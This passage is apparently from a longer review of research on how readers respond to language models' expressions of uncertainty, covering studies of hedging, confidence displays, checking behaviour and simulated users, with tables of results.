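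The models in these experiments were small, with 7 billion parameters in Damani and colleagues' work and no more than about 4 billion in Tan and colleagues', so it is uncertain how well the method works for the largest models. The experiments also didn't give the models Kumaran's choice between committing to an answer and abstaining. The higher AUROC shows that training can make stated confidence a better guide to correctness, but a model trained this way might still commit to answers for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Repeating Kumaran's test before and after such training would show whether the gap narrows.

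## How readers respond to a language model's expressions of uncertainty

Most people who use a language model never see a confidence score, so they judge from the wording of its answer how far to believe it. Even a model with accurate internal confidence can mislead them if all its answers sound equally sure. Researchers have measured how well answers convey the model's confidence to readers, and have tried to show its uncertainty through hedges, coloured words, diagrams and percentages.

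### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) compared models' token-probability confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Each model then explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

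The same answers therefore had two sets of scores, one from the model and one from readers. The calibration gap is the difference between their calibration errors, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{readers}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{readers}}.$$

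The "matched" rows in this table come from a second experiment, in which the wording reflected the model's confidence.

| Model | Source of the score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Model | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
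| | Readers, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Model | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw the models' default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. Readers also believed the answers too readily, especially on the exam questions.

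The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence. To cover all levels of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included far more questions that the model was unsure about than a user would normally ask. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with, but on only 63% of those they showed to readers. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident, but the choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC.

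The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers' belief closely followed the stated confidence, but they also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation least. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

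### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In that experiment, the hedges were unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matched hedges, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the judgments where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. With this selection, GPT-3.5's calibration gap fell from 0.160 to 0.046 and its discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. PaLM2's gaps narrowed less, to 0.071 and 0.094. GPT-4o mini's readers were better calibrated than the model, which had been underconfident, but a discrimination gap of 0.092 remained.

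These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same judgments. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, a little more than half of the improvement seen with the best cut-offs. On the other hand, no reader used a system whose hedges were matched throughout, and people who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

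The hedged explanations also differed in content. The researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and in one physics example its short explanation named a different option as correct. A reader could have doubted the model's answer without noticing the hedge. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 instead rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. The gaps narrowed by similar amounts, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on explanations that contradict the answer.

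Matching the model's hedges to its confidence helped participants see which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Like Anna in the income-prediction example, they had no better answers to replace the doubtful ones with.

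### First-person and impersonal hedges

A hedge can be more useful to someone who can look up the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

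One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |
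| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |

(The first group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but their evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within the impersonal group, agreement was much lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%), a larger drop than in the first-person group (73.4% against 79.5%).

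The wordings differed most clearly in how people felt about the system. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it in future, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 for those who saw impersonal hedges. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. More of the impersonal group blamed hard questions or conflicting information.

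Hedges also changed what people relied on. In the first-person group, participants reported using the AI's answer as a basis for 73% of their decisions when it had no hedge and 57% when it had one. They reported searching the internet for 23% of their decisions when the answer had no hedge and 34% when it had one.

Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, a hedge could not reveal which answers were wrong. It could only make people more careful, and care pays off when half the answers are wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability $a$, a random hedge changes accuracy by

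$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

percentage points. This is positive only when $a$ is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, with a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, the limit is about 57%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a system that is usually right should hedge selectively.

People who saw first-person hedges from the AI still did slightly worse than people who had no AI. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance. Its page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

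### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A model may assign high confidence to the claim that a medicine lowers blood pressure but low confidence to the dose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. The study's 192 participants, nearly all with university degrees but none with medical jobs, answered eight medical questions similar to Kim's. They could open the links in the AI's answer or use a search panel beside it. The AI was again right on half the questions.

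Participants saw the same answers in one of four displays. One showed no uncertainty. The output-level display used a bar to show one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The relation-level display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The token-level display shaded words in red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

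| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Relations between claims | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking individual improbable words in red made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. Readers may have assumed that the unmarked text was safe. But a false statement can consist entirely of probable words, and a word's low probability may only reflect a choice of phrasing.

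The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. This may have been an improvement, since people who were right about 65% of the time had rated their confidence above 4 out of 5. But they didn't rate their confidence as a probability, so the ratings can't be used to measure how overconfident they were.

The level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word shading came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores the model generated as text. The diagram also showed arguments that the other displays did not, so it was partly an explanation. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, because each level of detail calls for its own method. They also compared three displays on about a dozen measures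 with 48 people in each group, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

### When a confidence signal replaces checking

The relation-level display also made people check answers less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. More of them said they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that inspecting the diagram felt like verification, so people saw less need for an outside source. But the model that wrote the answer also produced everything in the diagram, so if it got the dose wrong, its arguments and scores could easily repeat the mistake.

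People may also take confidence as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about possible confidence displays in *When Should I Trust This?*. One took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Another said he would use the score to decide how much research to do himself.

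The second user's approach is sensible if the score is accurate. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, that checking costs $c$ and always reveals an error, and that the answer is right with probability $p$. Checking is then worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

If a mistake would waste an hour and checking takes six minutes, the user should check whenever the chance of error is above 10%. A score of 95% is therefore a good reason to skip the check. But if answers with that score are right only 75% of the time, skipping the check saves six minutes and wastes an average of fifteen. The user also loses the chance to discover that the confidence is unjustified, as with Sah and colleagues' confident advisers.

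A confidence signal can lead people to check an answer when it is low and to skip checking when it is high. Kim's hedges expressed only doubt, so they could only encourage checking. The relation-level diagram showed both high and low scores, and it seems to have had both effects. People who saw it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, about the same as the overall rate without a display, but on only 16% of those it got right. The checks they skipped would mostly have confirmed correct answers, and their accuracy was not significantly lower. The display might do more harm where the model's errors are harder to notice or where checking is more effective. Checking was not very effective here, and one participant who reported verifying answers carefully got only half of them right.

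Outside experiments, hedges seem to prompt only a little more checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers. The ratio of replies that questioned an answer to replies that accepted it was about 10% higher when the answer had uncertain wording (for example, 11 to 70 instead of 10 to 70). Replies counted as questioning if they asked the chatbot for its source or grounds, and the records don't show whether users looked elsewhere. The hedges may not have caused the difference, because chatbots may hedge more on answers that people would have questioned anyway.

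Users who want to check an answer may also find few sources in it. Biswas and Lin classified users' replies as accepting, questioning or disputing an answer. Of the replies they could classify, 31.9% followed an answer that mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% followed one with a written web address. Some links may have been lost when users exported their conversations.

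### Words and numbers

Kim and Steyvers both expressed the model's uncertainty in words, which fit naturally into an answer but have no fixed numerical value. Warren and colleagues review research finding that people interpret phrases such as "very confident" very differently. Two readers who would both act only above 75% confidence will make opposite decisions if one takes "likely" to mean 60% and the other 85%.

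Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such phrases on behaviour in a simulated trivia task. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each phrase:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
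| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

People responded similarly to the most and least confident phrases but were divided over those in the middle. They relied on the model about half the time when it said "pretty sure" and 80% of the time when it said "pretty certain", though many writers would use the two interchangeably. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The rates also don't show what probability people had in mind. Two readers could agree that "pretty sure" means 75% and still differ on whether to rely on the model, because they accept different levels of risk.

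Nobody can check the calibration of words such as "likely", also, unless the developer assigns them probabilities. If 70% of the answers marked "likely" are right, nobody can say whether the word was too strong without knowing what probability it stands for.

A percentage avoids both problems, but readers may disagree about what it measures. Some of Warren's interviewees took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. A bare percentage also gives no reason for the doubt. "I couldn't find a source for the dose" is less precise than "70%", but the reader can see what to look up.

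Most of the interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. In a later experiment by the same researchers, however, people trusted answers labelled as high or low confidence slightly more than answers with percentages, by about 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, some with "85%" or "30%", some with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", and others with only sources or nothing extra.

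The level of confidence had little effect in any format. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Anyone who took 85% and 30% as the chances of a correct answer should have rated the two much further apart. But participants judged a single screenshot and had no incentive to be accurate, so they may have given the display little attention. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

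None of these experiments tested whether people make different final decisions when the same calibrated confidence is given in words rather than numbers. A designer could also use both, as in "I am 60% confident that", an example from Microsoft's guidance. The number would state how confident the system is, and a sentence after it could give the reason. Kim's experiment tested only hedges without numbers, so it provides no evidence about this combination.

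### Simulated readers

Testing every new phrase on people is slow and expensive, so developers might like to use language models as stand-ins. Wang and Hu tried this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), using an experiment from *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou et al., 2024). In the original, 50 people saw questions on five subjects and the beginning of an AI's answer to each, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the full answer or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu gave several open models the same questions and the same choice.

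The largest models they tested had 72 billion parameters or fewer. This table averages the five subjects for people and for two of those models:

| Wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ("I'm certain it's") | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate ("I think it's") | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Weak ("I'm not sure it's") | 9% | 11% | 0.3% |

Both models correctly ranked the three kinds of wording by how much people relied on them, but a developer could have guessed that order without an experiment. They were much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Going from weak to strong wording raised people's reliance by 77 percentage points but Mistral Small's by only 32. Some smaller models' choices hardly changed with the wording. One always chose to look up the answer, and another relied on most answers even when the wording was weak.

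The simulated users were no better at predicting how reliance varies between subjects. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences were off by an average of 8.3 percentage points, while assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second experiment with 50 people would have differed from the first by about 3.5 points.

These results don't rule out that other models could simulate human readers better. Wang and Hu tested none of the leading commercial models and had only one small human experiment for comparison. Its published data include average rates but not individual choices, so Wang and Hu had to guess which phrase went with which question. A stronger model might match the human averages more closely, but its training data might include the published results. A convincing test would compare the model's predictions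 with human data collected afterwards. For now, simulated users might help a developer find confusing instructions before a study, but they can't show how much a hedge will change what people do.
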